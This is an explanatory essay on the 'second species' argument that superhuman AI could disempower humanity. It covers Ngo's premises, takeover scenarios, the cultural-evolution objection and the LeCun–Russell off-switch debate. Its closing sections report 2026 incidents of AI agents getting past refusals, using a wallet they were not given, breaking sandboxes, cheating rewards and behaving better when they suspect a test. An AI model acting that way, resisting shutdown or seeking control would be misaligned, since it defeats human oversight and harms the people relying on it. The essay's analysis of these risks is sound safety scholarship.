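# The second species argument: humans, chimpanzees and AI disempowerment

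## The argument, its premises and the case for it

According to the second species argument, humans rather than chimpanzees or gorillas control the Earth because humans are better than other animals at developing technology and organising large societies. If people build AIs that are better still at those things, and the AIs do not want to obey humans, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on the planet and lose control of its future.

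The name comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report by Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI. Ngo puts "species" in quotation marks because AIs are not organisms. They have no biological bodies and no place in the tree of life, and people make them deliberately. The word here means a group with its own capabilities and goals, and the argument does not depend on biology.

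The comparison is much older than the name. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, asked what creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were already building it. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to live rather comfortably. Alan Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on BBC radio, said that even if people could keep thinking machines in their place by cutting the power at crucial moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He likened the danger to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought it much closer. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015), in *What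 happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, observed that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on chimpanzees. In response to the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI, he asked why chimpanzees had never done the same to humans. His answer was that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligent AI would do better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that other species "survive only because we deign to allow it". In 2019 he gave the worry another name, the gorilla problem, which asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

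### Three statements of the argument

The shortest version of the argument has a single premise. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) says roughly that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that performs at human level on a wide range of tasks, including tasks outside its specific training.) Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" and values it as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. In a footnote, he says that with time for another sentence he might add that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, people will be unable to stop them. This addition matters because a more powerful species is a threat mainly if it wants something that humans do not.

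Katja Grace and Nathan Young set out the argument in four steps in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. The first is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities. The second is that another "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would come to dominate humans in the same way. The third is that AI will in effect be such a species, and the conclusion is that AI will dominate humans.

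A second version of the argument, *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) by Grace, Young and Josh Hart, is on the AI Impacts wiki. It credits human dominance to cognitive ability alone and leaves out coordination. It takes dominance to mean, concretely, that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it. It also claims that once humans lose control, the future "will lose most of its value". The blog version's conclusion covers only who is in charge. The wiki's added claim is a judgement about how well things go afterwards, and it needs separate support. Butler's letter, for example, though tongue in cheek, had humans lose their supremacy and end up better off.

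Ngo's statement is the most detailed. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, Ngo argues, there is a "significant chance" that:

1. people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own over many steps, and their goals will be large in scale;
3. those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want and trade off against human goals;
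4. the development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Premises 2 and 3 have no counterpart in AI Impacts' four steps. They appear in a different entry on the same list, "competent non-aligned agents", in which humans build AIs that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control to them. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often describe the same catastrophe through different concepts, and these two entries overlap almost completely. So two people who say they accept the second species argument may well be accepting different claims.

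AI Impacts' and Ngo's versions also differ in the kind of reasoning they use. An argument from analogy alone holds that AIs will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, so the outcome will be similar. Anyone who finds a relevant difference need not accept the conclusion, and differences are not hard to find. Carlsmith, discussing the related image of aliens on their way to Earth, points out that in this case people get to build the aliens. Chimpanzees had no hand in designing humans. A causal argument identifies what produced human control and then considers whether AIs would have more of it. It can still hold despite any number of differences between AIs and apes, provided the cause is present. AI Impacts starts with a causal claim, but then moves from apes to AIs with the phrase "in the same way", without describing how AIs would gain control. Ngo tries to describe how this would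 happen and what would prevent it.

### Superintelligence, goals and misalignment

The first premise is demanding because Ngo uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that does better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. The case that this is possible rests largely on the limits of brains. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but can travel at the speed of light in computers. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo suggested to the host, Daniel Filan, a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, and their computers, run a thousand times faster. He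 asked what they would have after the equivalent of 500 years, which would take six months at that speed. Ngo conceded that these scientists would have trouble engaging with the outside world, which would not speed up with them, and he spoke of the resulting progress as taking years or decades.

The second premise is open to challenge because an AI can be very capable without being much of an agent. Ngo breaks a system's goal-directedness into six abilities, each a matter of degree: being aware of itself as part of the world, planning, choosing between plans by their outcomes, being sensitive to effects far away in space and time, pursuing one plan in a unified way, and adapting when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of them, and a GPS navigator that steers drivers around congestion has one or two to a slight degree. Ngo thinks these abilities do not simply emerge with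 intelligence and that training has to select for them, so a system trained mainly to answer questions might answer some that no human can and still lack all six.

Two considerations push the other way. Some of the most valuable jobs, such as running a company, require choices based on worldwide consequences over years, so developers will want AIs that think on that scale. And goals that an AI learns on small tasks may stretch to large ones. Some people today hope to influence the world centuries from now, though evolution never selected their ancestors for caring about anything so remote. Against that, a reply in the discussion below the chapter uses the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, and hardly anybody does it, because "get a coffee" is not a goal that people extend to such lengths. An AI's goals could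 have the same modesty. (Whether large-scale goals would make AIs seek power is a further dispute.)

Ngo gives two reasons for misalignment: human desires are complex, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Earlier writers often presented the problem as one of badly worded wishes. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make humans smile. Once it becomes superintelligent, it sticks electrodes into their facial muscles. Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people write down but cannot specify completely. Ngo adds that rewards in training shape an AI's goals only indirectly, so even if developers worded the objective perfectly, the AI may come to have a different goal.

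### How AIs might gain control

Even if the first three premises are true, AIs could still fail to end up in charge. Ngo illustrates this objection to his own argument with the example of a modern human sent back to the Stone Age with only today's knowledge. Scientific knowledge makes modern people far more capable than Stone Age humans, but he very much doubts that this one person could take over the world. They could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have almost no infrastructure to use.

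Most of these limits don't apply to software. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained an AGI probably has enough to run many copies. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack hardware and make thousands of duplicates of itself. At that point, Ngo writes, intuitions about a "single AGI" are out of date and the "second species" wording fits better. In the equivalent Stone Age story, thousands of travellers in instant contact with one another would arrive in a world already full of machines they know how to operate. This removes the main reasons why the lone traveller loses, though it doesn't show that the thousands would win.

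On this account, greater intelligence brings power through two channels, new technology and large-scale coordination. Both helped humans take control of the world and contributed to later shifts such as the industrial revolution. The relevant comparison is between all the misaligned AIs on one side and humans and all the aligned AIs on the other. If the misaligned AIs are much stronger in both respects, they should be expected to develop more technology and use it to gather more resources, unless people constrain them tightly or they coordinate badly among themselves. A good supply of aligned AIs could change this result.

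However, Ngo also argues that taking over the world is very hard. People in power generally act to protect their position when they see it eroding, and they reason better about concrete dangers than distant ones. Solutions that nobody has thought of yet may seem obvious once people face the problem.

Humans could lose control gradually. In a scenario Ngo takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AIs gain influence within the existing economy and political system, partly by taking over companies and institutions and partly because people hand them over. Eventually society could not recover if its automated systems all failed together, after which the AIs have no incentive to follow human laws. The economist Robin Hanson has described a similar economy, dominated by computer emulations of human minds. In both scenarios, humans lose influence because they are less competitive at the important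 tasks, without any single AI seizing the world. Large corporations already amass power while most people disapprove of their goals, but they face some pressure to respect human values because humans staff them. Groups of AIs would not face this pressure.

AI could also gain power faster, through a technological breakthrough. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have described a single AI gaining power largely independently of the wider economy, through superhuman nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. Their descriptions are vague because these technologies do not exist. Ngo still thinks it very likely that some future technology would give decisive power to its sole possessor, but he doubts whether AI could develop quickly enough for one system to get so far ahead.

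He thinks four factors decide whether humans stay in control: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, the constraints on their deployment, and political and economic coordination among people.

The speed that matters most is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If an AI's intelligence increases by a small amount, δ, it can design a better successor than it could before. Ngo's long-run question is whether the successor's improvement is larger or smaller than δ. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial gain is 1. If each gain is 1.5 times the previous one, the next three are 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4, and progress keeps accelerating. If each gain is half the previous one, the next three are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the total, including the original gain, never passes 2. Following an argument of Yudkowsky's, Ngo expects progress to become much faster eventually,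 because AIs can use their discoveries to build larger and faster minds, which humans never could. He is much less sure when this will happen. The feedback might make little difference until AIs are already superintelligent. The evidence on sudden jumps is mixed. Some game-playing systems went quickly from top amateur to superhuman after long development, while chess programs improved steadily for decades.

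Transparency would help because people who can tell that a system is planning treachery can shut it down first. Researchers can read and alter every connection in a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, although findings about one design may be obsolete by the time the next is built. Weaker AIs could also give warning. If systems slightly below human level keep trying to deceive their supervisors, stronger ones presumably will too. But Ngo suggests that any AI clever enough to realise that treachery is an option might also realise that it would not work yet. In that case, there would be no warning until an AI appeared that expected to succeed.

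Developers could deploy AGIs on secure hardware and allow them only pre-approved actions, such as answering questions. To Ngo, this seems significantly safer than a world where almost everyone has an AGI assistant on their phone, but less likely in a competitive market. Restraint would therefore take coordination, and he does not advise relying on much of it, because countries have coordinated poorly on global warming, a well-documented problem that worsens slowly. Agreement would be easier if AI passed human level over decades rather than weeks, and if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would plainly be catastrophic in stronger ones. A reader commenting on the chapter is more pessimistic, arguing that people can be relied on to fight one another, and will recruit AGIs as allies, remove their constraints and give them resources for the fight. In that case there may be no united human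 side for aligned AIs to join.

### How much confidence the premises deserve

Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligence. Control comes next, then misalignment, and the claim about large-scale goals comes last, so the order is 1, 4, 3, 2. Each judgement assumes that the earlier premises are true. This is why control can rank so high in spite of all the obstacles: what he finds likely is that AIs would gain control if they were superintelligent agents with misaligned goals, which is much weaker than finding it likely that they will. The chance that the whole argument holds is then a product:

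P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

He assigns no probabilities to these premises. Invented values that fit his ordering might be 0.9 for superintelligence, 0.6 for large-scale goals, 0.7 for misalignment and 0.8 for control, which multiply to about 0.30. Someone who agrees on everything except goals, and gives that premise 0.2, would get about 0.10. That one disagreement cuts the estimated risk by two-thirds, although this person still thinks that misaligned superintelligent agents would very probably take control. People who disagree about the total may therefore disagree about only one premise, and it is worth finding out which. The product covers only this danger. Ngo counts the misuse of AI to develop weapons, and a greater centralisation of economic power in human hands, as separate concerns.

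Ngo considers the argument important even if the probability of catastrophe is modest. He borrows a comparison from Russell: if a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people could doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still have good reason to prepare. But Ngo warns that it would be misleading to claim that AI safety would still be a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. A figure that low would probably mean that the concepts and arguments contained some fundamental confusion, which should be cleared up before other work began.

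His own doubt is about his arguments on goals, which he says may rely too heavily on anthropomorphism. But he cannot see how to avoid it, because the main reason to expect AGI to be a major event at all is human history, in which intelligence came together with a "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

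## Was it intelligence that put humans above other apes?

The second species argument starts from the claim that humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the Earth because individual humans are more intelligent. If so, a machine more intelligent than humans seems likely to take their place. Many critics think humans instead owe their position to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone. For example, most people can learn arithmetic, but few would have invented Arabic numerals. If accumulated knowledge put humans in control, a machine more intelligent than a human would not necessarily displace them.

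### The case against cleverness

Humans and chimpanzees are only one case of a more intelligent species dominating a less intelligent one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, looks for other cases and finds no general pattern. Chimpanzees don't control the leopards and lions they live alongside, and are fairly often killed by them. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them in any obvious way. If intelligence generally brought dominance, the most intelligent animal in each habitat should dominate it, and this doesn't seem to happen. The author suspects that some qualitative difference separates humans from all other animals. A similar gap may separate humans from future AIs, but the author has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

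Human history supports the same conclusion. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old and farming roughly 12,000, so the species spent about 94% of its existence without farms, and longer still without cities or writing. One commenter on the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who claims in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". That is probably too strong. Another commenter replies that early humans already relied on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from one another, so they were on a different path from chimpanzees long before they farmed. It is harder to dispute Chapman's other point, that human power rose dramatically with the industrial revolution, almost certainly without a rise in innate intelligence.

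The same discussion draws on *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers lived, because they lacked local knowledge. Some isolated peoples lost the ability to make complex things such as boats once their numbers fell below a critical size, though their brains had not changed. Chimpanzees even beat people on some tests of working memory.

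The more intelligent side also doesn't always win a direct contest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve. Chess and Go are poor models for such encounters, because in those games the stronger thinker wins.

### Tests on children and apes

Psychologists can test the cultural explanation by comparing apes with children too young for school. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should be ahead by about the same margin on every kind of task. If humans have instead specialised in learning from one another, the children should be about level with apes at handling the physical world but well ahead in dealing with other minds.

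Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. In the physical tasks, they tracked a reward as cups changed places, compared quantities or chose a tool that would work. In the social tasks, they copied the solution to a puzzle, followed someone's gaze or worked out what a person was trying and failing to do.

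| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Telling from a rattle where food is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing a person to hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

This is close to what the cultural explanation predicts. The toddlers and apes differed most in copying. After an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside, the toddlers did the same, while the apes tried to bite and break the tube, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

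The social result depends heavily on that one task, however. The social score averages three scales, and copying makes up one of them, with only three trials per participant. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Herrmann and colleagues also noticed that the children were ahead on the physical tasks that required them to judge causes before touching anything. They acknowledged that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would be much closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

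The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with far more experienced animals. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. On physical tasks the two groups were about level at two, but by four the children had moved ahead and the apes had not improved. Supporters of the cultural explanation would expect this, because they think early social learning improves every other skill. The result also fits the view that human intelligence is greater and takes longer to show.

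A different objection, from the primatologist Frans de Waal, was that humans had tested both the children and the apes, so only the apes had to read another species' gestures. This could have handicapped them in exactly the tasks where they did badly. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pressed the criticism in *Comparing social skills of children and apes*, a letter to *Science*, and Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2008) replied in the same issue. The original paper had already addressed this concern. Earlier experiments with these social tasks gave no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape, and bolder apes, presumably more at ease, did no better on the social tasks than shy ones.

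Later work gives de Waal's side some support. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens. The birds broadly matched the chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial tasks. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them. When other researchers gave the battery to parrots, with experimenters who had not raised them, the parrots performed at chance, although parrots do well in other studies. So familiarity with the tester may matter a lot. Pika and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the data on children and chimpanzees that did not support the division into physical and social skills.

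Ravens perform about as well as chimpanzees on these tests but have no more control over their surroundings, so the scores seem to be a poor guide to power. Intelligence could still be part of the explanation, because copying a puzzle's solution is itself a mental ability, and in Henrich's account larger brains and richer culture each drove the growth of the other. The tests count against the idea that humans gained their power through sheer problem-solving, but leave open the possibility that they gained it through an unusual talent for learning.

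### Animal culture and human culture

Culture in the plain sense is common among animals. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, report evidence for it in all the main groups of vertebrates and, at least in the laboratory, in insects. One or two humpback whales began to smack the water with their tails while hunting fish, and over 26 years the habit spread through social ties to 241 of 653 known whales. Researchers taught one captive chimpanzee a two-step way of getting food out of a box, which no chimpanzee had found unaided. The method spread through its group and then to a second and a third. When the model is another chimpanzee, chimpanzees evidently copy far better than a score of 10% suggests.

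Researchers still dispute whether any nonhuman animal's culture accumulates. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, hold that only human culture has indisputably produced technology that no individual could invent alone. Some recent experiments challenge this claim, including those in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* and *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Sceptics favour the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which holds that apes do not copy know-how at all. On this view, each ape reinvents a behaviour that was already within its reach, so the group only appears to have a tradition. Pigeons improve their flight routes over successive generations, which some researchers count as cumulative culture, but *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge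 in artificial navigators* describes this reading as controversial for much the same reason. Even if these improvements do count, they are far simpler than human technologies such as metalworking.

Miu and colleagues also ran a computer tournament that suggests why cleverness and cultural success don't always go together. Entrants submitted 51 strategies, each a set of rules for when a simulated agent should experiment, copy others, improve a behaviour it already had, or use what it knew. Agents generally did not benefit from the time they spent improving a behaviour. Strategies that improved behaviours selectively did best while the population's techniques were still getting better, but simple copying did well once those techniques were highly refined. A society can apparently become very capable while most of its members copy without much discernment.

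Human culture developed gradually. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) took 103 practices that appeared during the Palaeolithic and worked out what kind of teaching each would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. Over 3.3 million years, practices and teaching became more complicated together. People could explain things openly to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, and modern language seems to have reached a tipping point between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

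### Would AIs have the same advantage?

The cultural objection does most damage to versions of the argument that credit human dominance to cognitive ability alone. Ngo credits technology and large-scale coordination, both of which rest on culture, so he can accept most of the history and draw a different conclusion from it. In *AGI safety from first principles* he names three ways in which AIs could outstrip people: people can copy them, they can learn from one another, and they can help to design better successors. If accumulated knowledge shared among many minds is what made humans powerful, AIs may have more of it. (Ngo thinks their advantages in data, computing power and algorithms may be larger still, but stressed the others because they had received less discussion.)

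Copying is the easiest of the three to illustrate. It takes 20 or 30 years to raise and train a human expert, and the next one has to start again from birth. In September 2026 OpenAI set its AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. Researchers had wondered about this for decades, according to *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). About 10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours, according to the figures in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (TechSpot, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of continuous work for one agent. No human institution could assemble 10,000 specialists for about four days and have them all start at once. Still, OpenAI chose the problem and supplied the machines, and one project isn't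 a culture, which would require later agents to build repeatedly on what earlier ones had found.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* grants that AIs will very likely be much better than people at passing on and storing knowledge, but doubts that this would give them the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees barely accumulate knowledge, and going from that to accumulating a great deal may have made nearly all the difference for humans. AIs would only accumulate it faster. One commenter goes further, saying that a species either accumulates culture or does not, so AI could never have such an advantage over humans.

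This is the best answer to Ngo, but the evidence does not fit the all-or-nothing version well. If Colagè and d'Errico are right, our ancestors did not cross a single threshold. And every human society has cumulative culture, yet some have been enormously more powerful than others. The societies that lost their boats had fewer people to retain the knowledge, and industrial countries had the same kind of brains as everyone else. Among humans, at least, the amount of accumulated knowledge and the speed of adding to it have mattered a great deal. To illustrate a difference in speed alone, one commenter imagines waking for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, and being overwhelmed by the developments after a few such days. As the commenter says, the comparison works only if fast AIs fill the whole world. Much of the world's work, such as growing crops or running clinical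 trials, will not speed up just because someone is thinking faster.

Today's AIs learned from human writing, and another commenter doubts that anyone could have got much out of a language model in 1950, even with the right code and computers, because there was no internet to train it on. Learning this way shows that AIs can absorb a culture, but better evidence that they can add to one comes from AI proofs that no human had found.

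### Power, and people who use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the comparison between species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that intelligence is poorly defined and cannot be measured on one scale across species, and that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, but people have gained so much power through knowledge and tools that they are "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

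Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They divide loss of control into two steps, from capability to power and from power to harm. They say people who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and instead try to make sure that an all-powerful AI would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power. They point to methods engineers already use, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and building circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit.

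According to the essay, there are relatively few real-world tasks in which human limitations are so severe that AI can leave people far behind, as it has in chess. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. In forecasting, it argues, chance limits accuracy and good human teams are already close to that limit. It criticises existing tests of persuasion because the person being persuaded has too little at stake, and may only have to say whether they believe something or give up a £20 bonus to charity. The essay acknowledges that its predictions need to be more precise, since an AI might win merely by being better calibrated or more patient. A fair trial would also have to allow the human teams some simple automated tools.

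Results in mathematics can't settle either of those predictions, but they count against the essay's broader one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) adds that OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts on a single day in October, each solving a well-known open problem. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics.

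Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply available, which is that mathematics is like chess in the ways that matter to their argument. A computer can check the answer, mistakes do little harm, and the system can try again at once. Their essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because every round of learning had to be safe on real roads. Elections and drug trials are more like driving. The worry is how many other tasks have results a computer can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything with a definite test, including the work of making AI better, which would be Ngo's third advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that work is more likely to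 be automated gradually than in a sudden break.

They could also point out that Alpöge was a person using AI, which is the combination they recommend looking at. Häggström describes the human contribution as "judicious and patient prompting". That leaves Alpöge a real part in the result, but it suggests that Claude supplied most of the mathematics. The less of the thinking the human does, the harder it is to say that the pair is more capable than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for chess, where a human working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it.

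How much of the comparison still holds then depends on whether people can control AI. An AI adds to human power while it does what people want, but not once it is misaligned and has escaped its constraints. Ngo already counts aligned AIs on the human side, so the two camps agree more on this point than they seem to. They differ over how likely misaligned AIs are to gain much power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to help keep AI under control, because badly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth buying, and they expect regulation to help where that pressure falls short. Their analysis leaves out military AI, whose buyers may accept more risk to gain an advantage over an enemy.

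## Would AI compete with humans, and would its dominance be a disaster?

Some critics accept that AIs will become more capable than people but still reject the conclusion. Some of them think AIs would not want to take control. Others point out that powerful countries and species often leave weaker ones alone, so humans could do reasonably well even as the weaker party.

### The drive to dominate

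In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the first of these objections in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two occurred together in our ancestors, violent, social primates among whom intelligence helped individuals to win rank and have offspring. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. In animals, natural selection did that by building survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. AI never went through natural selection, so in their view it could be highly intelligent without any such instinct and would serve whatever goals people set for it.

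Zador and LeCun's examples are elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over mates, which Zador and LeCun take as a sign that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

LeCun later went further in a social media post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He wrote that AI would without doubt surpass humans in every domain, and that humans would remain the "apex species" all the same, because they would set the agenda. He compared future AIs to the staff of a politician or business leader, who are often more intelligent than the boss and mostly don't want the boss's job. (Staff also have other reasons to be loyal, such as their salaries and the law, and generals have deposed presidents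 in spite of them.)

This objection applies to the premises about goals. It doesn't dispute the premise about superintelligence, which LeCun endorses. Ngo is already least confident in the premise about large-scale goals, partly because he concedes that human success required a drive to survive as well as intelligence.

The animal examples are weaker than they look, because "dominance" has two meanings. Among elephants it means rank within a group, but in the second species argument it means getting one's way when aims conflict, which a group can do without wanting to rule. For example, palm oil companies wanted land and cleared large areas of orangutan forest in Borneo and Sumatra to get it, though their owners presumably have no interest in ruling orangutans.

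### The coffee robot

Russell gave a more general reply when he, LeCun and Zador discussed the essay publicly on Facebook. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of a switch-off is 1%. The robot can expect a reward of 0.99 by leaving the human alone, or 1 by disabling the human, provided that doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore disable the human, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

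Much the same holds for almost any goal, since a machine that is switched off can do little to achieve it. Agents with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. The robot in the example gains only 0.01 by disabling the human, so even a small risk to itself would make the attack a bad choice. He added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable barrier around its off switch. Russell was not reassured, because safety researchers are trying to avoid machines that nobody can switch off.

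LeCun's answer was to change the objective so that harming a person counts as −100, which fetching a cup of coffee could never justify. He compared leaving out such a penalty to building a car without brakes. He also noted that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. If an AI misbehaved anyway, he argued, people could correct its objective, much as they use education to shape children and laws to restrain companies. As a last resort, they could build a specialised AI to defeat it.

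A penalty fixes the coffee example but doesn't resolve Russell's wider worry that people cannot specify objectives completely. Russell and LeCun also disagreed about what to conclude from Facebook's decision to stop setting its systems to maximise clicks. LeCun saw it as the normal correction of a bad side effect, while Russell saw it as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both are right about the case, but Facebook could make the correction because its systems did nothing to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, worried in the same discussion that more powerful systems would find it easier to exploit flaws in their objectives, and that each mistake would do more harm and leave less time to react.

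LeCun's remark about the coffee having arrived is probably his best point, because it shows how much an AI's incentives depend on the scale of its goal. An AI with a five-minute task has a reason to resist interference for five minutes, while one trying to make a company as profitable as possible has a reason to resist for years and would find extra money and computing power useful throughout.

### Misbehaviour by AI agents

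LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, so the argument had to rely on imagined robots. Companies now use AI agents widely, and some of them have misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. One agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both questioned in their written reasoning whether this was ethical or permitted, then went ahead. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers an earlier set of disclosures, including an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient".

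LeCun's supporters can point out that the agents with the hospital data and the wallet were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. Russell's supporters can reply that the cases follow the same pattern as his coffee robot, in which an agent with a modest goal meets an obstacle and can gain something useful by getting past it. The cases support Russell on how agents pursue their goals, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AIs will acquire goals that extend over years or across the world, which Ngo's premise requires.

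They also raise a difficulty for the claim that AI will serve whatever goals people set for it. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that doesn't detect a cheat rewards it anyway and makes further cheating more likely. If so, training favoured behaviour because it succeeded, whether or not anyone wanted it, which is something Zador and LeCun associate with natural selection.

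However, developers have made progress in correcting some of this. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the limits of its test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). LeCun predicted this kind of repair, but it depends on developers noticing the problem. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not learned of until August or September.

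The improvement is also hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and if so, 3.1% underestimates the rate in real use.

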